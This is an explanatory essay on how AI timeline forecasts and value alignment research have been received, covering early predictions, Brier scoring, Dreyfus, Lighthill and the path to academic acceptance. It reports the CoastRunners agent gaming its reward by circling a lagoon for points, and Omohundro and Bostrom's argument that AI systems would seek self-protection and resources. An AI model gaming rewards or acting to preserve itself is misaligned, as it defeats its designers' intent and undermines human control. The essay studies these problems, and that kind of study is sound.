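# How forecasts of AI progress and work on value alignment have been received

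## What is being judged: forecasts, risk claims and value alignment

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build computer systems that do tasks that require intelligence when people do them. Predictions about AI are as old as the field, which took its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and warnings are nearly as old. Scientists, journalists and governments have often dismissed both, sometimes with good reason.

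An AI progress forecast is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do and when. It may name a date or give a probability that something will happen by a date. A person's timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, very often human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all human work or tasks as well as people. Definitions of that level differ, so a forecaster who counts only desk work and one who also counts plumbing may name years far apart even if they agree about everything else. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking.

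### Three claims that travel together

People who worry about AI and people who dismiss the worry both tend to conflate three claims, though a person can accept any one of them and doubt another. The pace claim is that AI will improve fast. The risk claim is that AI will greatly change the world, or endanger it. The alignment claim is that getting an AI system to pursue what people want is a real research problem that researchers can usefully work on.

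Someone can, for instance, expect very fast AI progress and slow change in ordinary life. An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that would follow if AI systems did the work of improving AI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a new head of such work and that a start-up has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for it. Axios adds that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies would have to redesign how they work and governments would have to build expertise.

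The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has made the fullest argument for such a delay. In his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, he splits the path of an invention into four stages: a method such as the language model, a product built on it such as a code editor, early use, and the slow adaptation of people and institutions. He sees a big gap between models and products, and he expects the transformative effects to unfold over decades. He also doubts part of the claim about the pace of AI progress. In the essay behind the slides, as quoted in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, he and his co-author Sayash Kapoor reject "fast takeoff" scenarios. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, a group that expects fast progress, disputes the thesis that advanced AI will spread slowly and, separately, the thesis that AI progress has strict "speed limits".

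The alignment claim can be made without a forecast. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made it in a lecture at the end of 1959. Some of his friends expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) declined to give a date because he was no chess expert, and he thought the brain would remain better than the machine at some level for a long time. He worried that even without being superior, a machine could act faster than its owners could follow, so that they might understand what it was doing only after the damage was done.

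Conversely, a person may be willing to discuss the danger but see no research to be done about it. The computer scientist Michael Littman said in a 2015 interview that raising awareness and "scoping out possibilities" was fine, but he compared proposing specific safety mechanisms to designing airbags before anybody had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote him in *AI Risk Skepticism* and reply that AI systems already act in the world, so safety work has something to work on. Littman was speaking of AI with general intelligence, which nobody had built, so the reply answers him only to the extent that lessons from existing systems carry over to later ones. Whether they do is a question about research method, which a person's timeline does not answer.

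Accepting all three claims does not settle what to do, either. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks people might soon build a system able to develop its own successor. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) writes that it would be "an act of hubris or insanity" to think the technology is without risk, and in the next paragraph that building it is one of the best ways for humanity to advance. A reader who finds that combination strange disagrees with his policy, but may share all his expectations.

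### Value alignment and the boat race

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want, and the term also refers to research on that problem. The computer game CoastRunners gives a simple example. Players race boats round a course, but they score points for hitting targets along the way, not for progress. Researchers at OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and they used it as the reward when training an agent by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward.

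OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which Clark wrote with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets. It timed each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. The agent caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without needing to finish.

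The agent did what the reward specified, but the reward poorly captured what the researchers wanted. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, attributes the fault to a shaping reward, a bonus given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Such a bonus can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, this means that each position on the course has a fixed value and the agent gains or loses the difference when it moves between positions. The targets in the lagoon gave the boat points on every lap, whereas with a potential-based bonus a boat that circles back to its starting point gains nothing, because the gains and losses cancel.

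The fault in the boat game is easy to correct once somebody has watched the boat. It is harder to avoid such errors when nobody knows the loophole in advance, which is why researchers study alignment as a general problem and do not simply keep a list of bugs. OpenAI proposed letting the agent imitate human players, most of whom would try to finish, having people grade some of its runs, or carrying over a "common sense" reward from similar games. OpenAI also noted that the last approach might fail, because an agent trained on many games where leaving the road carries little penalty might learn to treat it as unimportant where the stakes are higher.

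Wiener had described the same error 56 years earlier, using the example of a bottle factory. If the factory is programmed for maximum productivity, its owner may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that we should make sure the purpose put into such a machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it", especially where people cannot interfere once the machine has started. The boat had the wrong purpose, but the researchers could switch it off, and OpenAI itself called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game. The case is therefore good evidence for the alignment claim but weak evidence for the risk claim, which needs further premises about how capable the systems are and how much people let them do. It has no bearing on the pace of AI progress.

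### How to score a forecast

To grade a forecast, people need an event defined clearly enough that they can later agree whether it happened, a date by which to check, and a probability. "Machines will play master chess in 10 to 25 years" gives an event and a date but no probability, so readers can't tell how confident the speaker was.

The usual measure for forecasts that include a probability is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In its common form today, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

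| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Squaring the error punishes bad misses and also encourages forecasters to report what they believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scheme that would not tempt them to do otherwise. If an event has true probability *p* and the forecaster announces *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster controls only the first term, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. If the true chance is 70 per cent, announcing 70 per cent gives an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for announcing 50 per cent and 0.30 for announcing 100 per cent.

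The second term is why a single outcome seldom settles anything. When a perfect forecaster says 70 per cent, the event will still fail to happen three times in ten, and the forecaster will score 0.49 each time. Suppose that one forecaster says 70 per cent, a rival says 40, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.09 and 0.36, which is a wide gap. But the event was only 1.75 times as likely on the first view as on the rival's (0.7 divided by 0.4), so someone who began undecided between them should now be about 64 per cent confident in the first. Five such results in a row, on unconnected events, would raise the ratio to about 16.

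Brier therefore scored series of forecasts. In his worked example, a forecaster made ten rain forecasts, and it rained three times. Brier added the error on "rain" to the error on "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2, double today's. The forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who couldn't tell one day from another and said 30 per cent every time would have scored 0.42, and the gap between the two scores is the evidence of skill. A longer series of 85 forecasts allowed a check of what is now called calibration, which is whether events given a certain probability happen about that often. The forecasts failed this check, since it rained only half the time when the forecaster put the chance at 80 per cent or more. Rain was still more frequent when the forecasts were high, so they were informative, but listeners needed to adjust them downward.

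People who forecast AI have few of these advantages. A weather forecaster learns within hours whether a forecast was right, and can use the climate record when there is no better evidence. That record is a reference class, a set of past events used to estimate the probability of a new one. There is no agreed reference class for the arrival of human-level AI, and many AI forecasts concern a single event decades away.

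Scoring works least well for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People in the field often state a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe, though they do not all mean the same catastrophe or the same period. If one person gives 5 per cent for this century, another gives 20, and the century passes safely, their scores are 0.0025 and 0.04. But the safe century was only about 1.2 times as likely on the lower estimate as on the higher, so it is weak evidence for the lower one. If extinction occurred, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Usable evidence about these forecasters therefore has to come from their reasoning or from their nearer-term predictions about what AI systems will be able to do, which can be scored.

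### Credibility, correctness and the targets of a dismissal

A forecast is correct if what it predicts happens. It is credible if the people who hear it have good reason at the time to take it seriously, whether or not they do. A weather forecaster with a strong record is credible even on a day when he turns out to be wrong, while a lucky guess about the year of an event can be correct without ever having been credible. Dismissing a forecast can therefore have been reasonable even though it came true, or foolish even though it failed, so anyone judging a past dispute over AI has to ask what the parties could have known at the time.

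Dismissals also differ in their target, which can be the claim, the evidence for it, or the person making it. Wiener met a dismissal of the claim. He wrote that much of the public "pooh-poohed" the danger because they assumed that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put into it. If that assumption held, evidence about particular machines would not matter. Wiener answered with a counter-example, a checkers program that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it.

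Narayanan instead criticizes the evidence, remarking that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. He can accept every test score as accurate and still deny that the scores support a conclusion about the economy. An opponent could answer him with measurements of useful work, but not with higher scores on the same tests.

Personal dismissals are the easiest to find. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) gathers a page of them from critics of AI safety, including "paranoid", "megalomaniacal" and "luddite". Supporters of AI safety also dismiss their opponents on personal grounds. Yampolskiy himself explains scepticism first by the sceptics' credentials, discounting non-experts and then AI researchers who do not specialise in safety, and then by the money that the industry stands to lose, although he also calls the sceptics very smart and ethical people.

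A speaker's record, training and interests do not determine whether a claim is true. They are still fair evidence of reliability, on either side of the dispute, when an audience cannot check an argument and has to decide whom to trust. Insults are not evidence of truth or reliability.

Some writers dismiss doubts about AI risk by the label they give them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy distinguish denial, which holds that AI poses no danger worth attention, from scepticism, which grants some danger but doubts its extent. The distinction is useful, but they then sort both by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that both are wrong. In an earlier survey, Yampolskiy defines denial as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, but the consensus he describes is largely that of the AI safety community. He does concede in the same survey, as many advocates do not,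 that "scepticism" is the reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligent systems, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist.

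## The early predictions of machine intelligence and their record

Sceptics about AI forecasts often point to the field's past. Between 1955 and 1970, several leading researchers predicted that machines would soon match people at particular intellectual tasks, or at nearly all of them, and the dates they gave have long passed.

### What the founders predicted

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed the Dartmouth workshop in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955. They conjectured that in principle every part of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it", but did not say when this would happen. The only claim they gave a timeframe was that ten men working for two months could make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use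 language, form abstractions or improve themselves.

The claim is modest and too vague to grade, but the organisers badly underestimated how hard AI would be. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He cites John McCarthy, who said fifty years after the workshop that it had disappointed him mainly because AI was harder than they had thought.

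Later forecasts were firmer and easier to check.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Came thirty years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | Came late; how late depends on what counts as important |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will write music that critics value | 1967 | Came late; how late depends on the critics |
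| Simon, 1960 | Machines will be able to do any work that a man can do | 1980 | Failed |
| Good, 1962 | An intelligence explosion will happen | 1978 | Failed |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Within a generation, so by the mid-1990s | Failed |

Herbert Simon announced the first three predictions at a conference banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk jointly as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. A mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, preserves some of the wording, including the prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years "unless the rules bar it from competition". IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

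Some people doubted the chess forecast at once. In the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a man who had read the articles on Simon and Newell's chess program recalls that he laughed because he "knew too much about chess". He was judging the evidence with the right expertise, since the forecast depended as much on how hard chess is as on how fast computers were improving.

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, said cautiously in 1961 that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and lived until 2016. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

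The British mathematician I. J. Good hedged more. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. This estimate assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he put the intelligence explosion in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was about 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962. Good was wrong each time, but he showed his uncertainty and revised his estimate. The Brier score penalizes a hedged miss like his less than a confident one.

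### How the story grew in retelling

Muehlhauser accepts that there was hype and says it peaked between 1956 and 1973. He thinks some of the founders expected human-level AI within a couple of decades. But he complains that people commonly exaggerate the best-known examples.

One of Muehlhauser's examples is Simon's statement that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser traces it to 1960, though writers often date it to 1965. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, face-to-face service, and some kinds of problem-solving. He based this on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work in which its lead is largest or its lag is smallest. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI.

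That reading is too generous. Comparative advantage can leave people with work even when machines could do all of it, and Simon distinguished what machines could do "technologically" from what would make economic sense. In context, he was not predicting mass unemployment by 1980, but his technical forecast was as bold as his critics say, and it failed.

Muehlhauser's case is stronger about a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. The journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach while Darrach was reporting on the robot Shakey, said the researchers never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months on its own,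 when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

So the most extreme quotation of the period is unreliable. Minsky later said he had shared McCarthy's view in those days that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. But the earliest record of this that Muehlhauser could find is from 1981, and nobody disputes what Minsky published in 1967.

The optimists were also a minority of those who had a view. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered, 27 per cent expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, notes that Michie's respondents were more pessimistic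 than the people behind six early public statements, and not much more optimistic than respondents to modern surveys. But the survey came near the end of the hype, so it is weak evidence of what researchers believed in 1957.

A panel discussion in 1961 provides better evidence. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a signatory of the Dartmouth proposal, said that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success", and that recognising patterns or translating languages might require a different type of computer. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, said he was no expert on computers and listed what they could not do. McCarthy objected that Pierce's picture was static. When Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

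### Dreyfus and the dismissal of an outsider

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial early case against the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He described a pattern in AI research of early success followed by grand claims, unexpected difficulty and then disappointment. He explained this pattern by arguing that people use context to settle what an ambiguous sentence means, recognise objects through unconscious processes, and play chess very differently from the programs of the time. He therefore doubted that researchers could reach general intelligence by continuing the kind of work that had produced their first results.

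Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judge that Hubert Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons. His worst errors came when he pushed his argument to extremes. He wrote that "the boundary may be near", that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people must think of "non-digital automata". Digital computers have since beaten the best human players at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He also failed to foresee that researchers would find new methods for the problems he had identified.

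Muehlhauser partly excuses Dreyfus. When Dreyfus wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something, he often meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s, as other parts of his report make clear. Armstrong and his co-authors think the text strongly suggests a limit on AI progress itself, a reading that Dreyfus's loose wording invited. On Muehlhauser's reading, Dreyfus correctly described a generation of software rather than making a false prediction about computers.

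AI researchers hardly answered Hubert Dreyfus, and when they did they often misstated his argument. He was partly to blame, because he compared their work to alchemy and ridiculed their claims. Daniel Crevier, a historian of AI, thought the field might have acted on some of Dreyfus's comments much earlier if he had made them less aggressively.

AI researchers ignored Dreyfus, and Armstrong and his co-authors think that people in 1965 had fair grounds for doubting him. He had no background in AI, contradicted the experts, and relied mainly on his own judgement. But he also knew the research in detail and made testable claims. Muehlhauser had expected to side with the researchers, since he had low hopes for a critique by a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger. He changed his mind when he read Dreyfus's report, but he adds that he will never know how it would have struck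 him without fifty years of hindsight.

A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong's online post about Dreyfus, raised a sharper objection, that Dreyfus always said no and so was only a "baseline predictor", like a classifier that assigns everything to the most common class. Brier's rain forecasts involve the same comparison with a baseline. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also explained correctly why the approaches of the 1960s would stall, which a baseline predictor cannot do. That is a good defence of the 1965 report, but it does not make Dreyfus a reliable guide to any later decade, because his reasons concerned particular methods that researchers later changed.

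### Lighthill and the money

In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed artificial intelligence research for Britain's Science Research Council. His main technical criticism concerned the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at each step, there are a million possible sequences after six steps and a trillion after twelve, so a method that solves a toy problem may be useless on a real one.

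He was right about most programs of the day, and people inside the field saw the same problem. When Danny Hillis first visited the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1974, it seemed to be growing very fast. After he joined it a few years later, he found that what worked in its simple demonstrations did not work on larger problems. But the combinatorial explosion was not a permanent barrier. Deep Blue also searched through sequences of moves, and it won with much faster hardware and better ways of judging positions.

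The British government used Lighthill's report as its basis for ending support for AI research in all but two universities. American cuts also had other causes. In 1966 a committee reported that there was no immediate prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. The Mansfield Amendment then required the defence research agency DARPA to favour work with a military purpose over basic research.

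Historians disagree about how deep the resulting slump was. Some date the first "AI winter", a period of low funding and expectations, from about 1973. But Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, wrote that the promise of applications sustained overall funding, and he called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Britain restored its funding in the 1980s.

The AI boom of the 1980s is a weak example of failed prediction because it rested mostly on expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions in one narrow job. One of them, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser thinks the hype was about commercial products of this kind. In one large collection of forecasts, he found only three predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating computer power.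 Researchers themselves coined the phrase "AI winter" at a 1984 panel, where senior scientists warned their colleagues against promising too much again.

### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Famous quotations are a poor sample, because people remember them for being wrong. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger sample, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected from the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, an AI risk organisation now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The sample contained 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for AI with roughly human abilities.

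Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster assigned a 50 per cent chance, or the median for a group of experts. When a forecaster predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, Armstrong used that date without adjusting it. He had to judge whether a speaker who used a phrase such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline. AI Impacts later pointed out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" might come out 50 years apart under this method, even if the forecasters meant much the same thing.

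Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala expected AI forecasts to be poor. Research on expertise suggests that experts do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback, such as forecasting the weather, and badly on unique tasks without it. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", progress that comes from more work and money, from "insight", which requires a new idea that nobody can schedule. Many forecasters predicted when computers would be powerful enough for AI without showing that computing power was all AI lacked.

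The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. One study compared 62 predictions it classed as expert with 33 it classed as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34 per cent) placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39 per cent) of the non-expert ones. The study concluded that the two groups were indistinguishable and that both favoured a date about 15 to 25 years away. A common explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too far off to embarrass anyone during a career. The study also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. It rejected the theory because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

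Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, a comparison of predictions by experts and non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column separating the two groups. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how each prediction was made. As a result, they counted a scientist who relied on intuition as an expert and one who offered a model as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, which also undermines their 2014 paper because it repeated the finding.

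Armstrong then redid the count with the predictions split into four groups. Among researchers who aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, 54 per cent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. Half of the predictions in the last group were for more than 75 years ahead. Each group contains few predictions, but the differences suggest that a forecaster's background matters a good deal. They may also reflect who chooses to work on AGI.

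In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) regretted the error but took some pride in having published the data that exposed it. He still thought AI experts were poor at predicting timelines, because they disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and the conditions for developing expertise are missing. Those are good reasons to distrust any single date, but they no longer support the stronger claim that experts know nothing that other people don't.

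The paper also found that failed predictions showed the same pattern as the rest, and took this as a bad sign for the recent ones. But only 15 predictions had failed, and the comparison is biased because a prediction made in 1990 for 2050 could not have failed by 2012, so the failures had to come from short forecasts or very old ones.

For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and entries collected in a biased way, and added some new entries. This left 65 predictions. Six made before 1980 look unusually optimistic, since all six had timespans shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, this would happen by luck only 1.6 per cent of the time. But the timespans were fairly similar in predictions made before and after 2000.

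The cleaned set is still not a fair sample of expert opinion. People who made public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people gave in surveys, presumably because those who expect AI soon have more reason to speak up. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the 65 predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, one close circle of futurists, or a single series of interviews. He rightly drew no strong conclusions from the pattern.

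### Five famous cases, and Kurzweil's score

The 2014 paper tried to replace general suspicion of AI predictions with a method for assessing them. It sorted predictions into four types: timelines, scenarios (what would follow if something happened), plans for building something, and claims about obstacles or about the field as a whole. It then identified what supported each prediction, which might be a causal model, a trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or the judgement of an expert or a non-expert. It applied the method to five cases, including the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's report.

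"The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions" rates the Dartmouth proposal highly by the standards of 1955. The researchers who wrote it had built computers and programs, broken the problem into parts, and solved hard problems before. Dreyfus had none of these advantages, yet he was the better forecaster. The usual signs of credibility favored the wrong side here, but the two cases were chosen for their fame, so they don't show how often that happens.

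The third case was the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" argument of 1980. Searle imagined himself following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese, a language he could not read, and concluded that a program could behave like a person without understanding anything. The argument sets no limit on what a machine can do, but the paper derives some predictions from it. One is that programs built on symbols with labels such as "block" would fail because their designers mistook the labels for understanding. The paper counts this prediction as correct, but it was derived when such programs were already known to have declined. A sympathetic grader can find a successful prediction in many old arguments that way.

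Steve Omohundro claimed that AI systems with almost any goal would develop "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources. "The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions" accepted that this could happen but said that further assumptions were needed to show it was likely. It noted, for example, that many people do not seek power or try to become more rational.

Only the fifth case was scored. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, which were split into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of these statements, taking them in random order. They were told to accept any that had come true by 2011.

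| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not classify | 58 | 11% |

One volunteer rated every statement, supplying almost a third of the ratings, but giving each volunteer equal weight changed the results by only about one percentage point. A second group, which worked without the same controls, was harsher and rated 57 per cent of the statements false or weakly false.

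The study found 42 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true and called this "impressive" for such specific claims. That judgement depends on how many of them an informed person would have expected in 1999 anyway, and the study had no such comparison. Kurzweil's own reviews credited him with 102 correct out of 108, or 127 out of 147. The study took the gap between his ratings and its own as a sign that he does not learn well from feedback.

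They trusted Kurzweil's trends more than his judgement. To test a trend, they imagined that history had gone slightly differently and asked whether the trend would still hold. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would hold under most such changes as long as there was a market economy and no great catastrophe. Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which covers biological evolution as well as technology, is less robust because a meteor or a worse plague could have shifted its dates far. His score for 2009 is therefore decent evidence that computing trends continue and that he can guess some of their uses. It is much weaker evidence about when machines will match people, which may depend on an insight whose timing cannot be predicted from hardware trends.

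### Does past failure discredit present forecasts?

The argument "They were wrong before, so they are wrong now" has some force. Simon and Newell said they based their ten-year forecast on recent results and the speed of research. Anyone who extrapolates from early success today is using a method that has failed badly before, and should explain why inferring general ability from current results is safer than inferring it from chess. The record is also a reason to avoid narrow dates and words like Minsky's "convinced".

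This record should lower our confidence in AI forecasts less if the failures were not independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a good forecasting method gets half of its dates right and a bad one gets a tenth. Six independent misses in a row are about 34 times as likely with the bad method as with the good one (0.9 divided by 0.5, to the sixth power). But many of the early forecasters shared the mistaken belief that the principles behind great chess were also behind all intelligent behaviour. If that belief caused all six failures, they count as little more than a single miss, which is only 1.8 times as likely with the bad method. The failures are even weaker evidence against later forecasters who do not share the belief.

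A missed date does not show that the event will never come. Simon's deadline for chess passed in 1967, and a sceptic in 1990 could have correctly said that he had misjudged it, but a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Forecasts fail in the same way when a technology is late as when it never arrives. Someone who says every year that a technology will not arrive in the next ten years will be right until the last decade before it does. Forecasts can also underestimate progress. Progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to Planned Obsolescence, a publication about AI.

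The failed predictions also count mainly against claims about how fast AI would progress. Wiener's worry that a machine might have the wrong purpose did not depend on when such machines would arrive, so the missed dates do not weaken it.

There may be less to learn from old forecasts than either side would like. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examined forecasts from any field that looked at least ten years ahead, and found many too imprecise to grade. Muehlhauser had earlier asked what he would have believed about AI in the 1960s. With fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he thought he might well have agreed with them. With more than 40 hours, he thought his view would probably have been closer to that of Shannon and Pierce. Nobody can check that guess, and hindsight may make it seem more plausible than it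 is. But Shannon and Pierce reached their view in 1961 by looking at which tasks were easy or hard for computers, when the field was too young to have a record of failure they could cite.

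## How value alignment became an accepted research subject

For decades after Wiener warned that a machine might pursue the wrong purpose, few computer scientists took up the problem. By the 2000s the people who wrote most about it were futurists, philosophers and members of online forums, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had helped found MIRI. The subject entered academic computer science between about 2009 and 2017. AI improved a great deal in those years, and advocates of the research also changed how they described the problem.

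### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. He commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Tom Dietterich. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

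*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the panel's co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group that studied these fears wanted to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explain "the overall comfort of scientists", and turn people's attention to shorter-term problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI.

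Horvitz and Selman did not explain this comfort. The closest they came was to contrast AI with biology in 1975, when biologists faced a sudden new ability to alter genes. AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, and its own scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing. That is a fair reason to doubt that dangerous systems were near, but no reason to think that people would control them if somebody built them. The panel did see value in research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", so it accepted a modest form of the alignment claim while rejecting the risk claim.

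In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Bart Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist". Five years on, he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, and he thought the main reason was that machine perception had finally begun to work. This is one chairman's impression, but he was well placed to notice such a change. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the roots of that long-running Stanford project to the panel.

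### *Superintelligence* and Russell's "moonshine"

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Much of its case for danger rests on two claims. The first, the "orthogonality thesis", is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The second, a view Bostrom shared with Omohundro, is that systems with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. If both claims are true, a very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal could do great harm without malice.

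Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, defended the thesis that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A self-driving car accepts any address as its destination, he wrote, and making it a better driver will not make it refuse addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had objected that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems". Russell replied that the machine might fully understand the problems, but they would not count as problems under its objective. His reply holds for a machine that pursues a fixed objective, but it does not show that engineers will build very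 capable machines that way.

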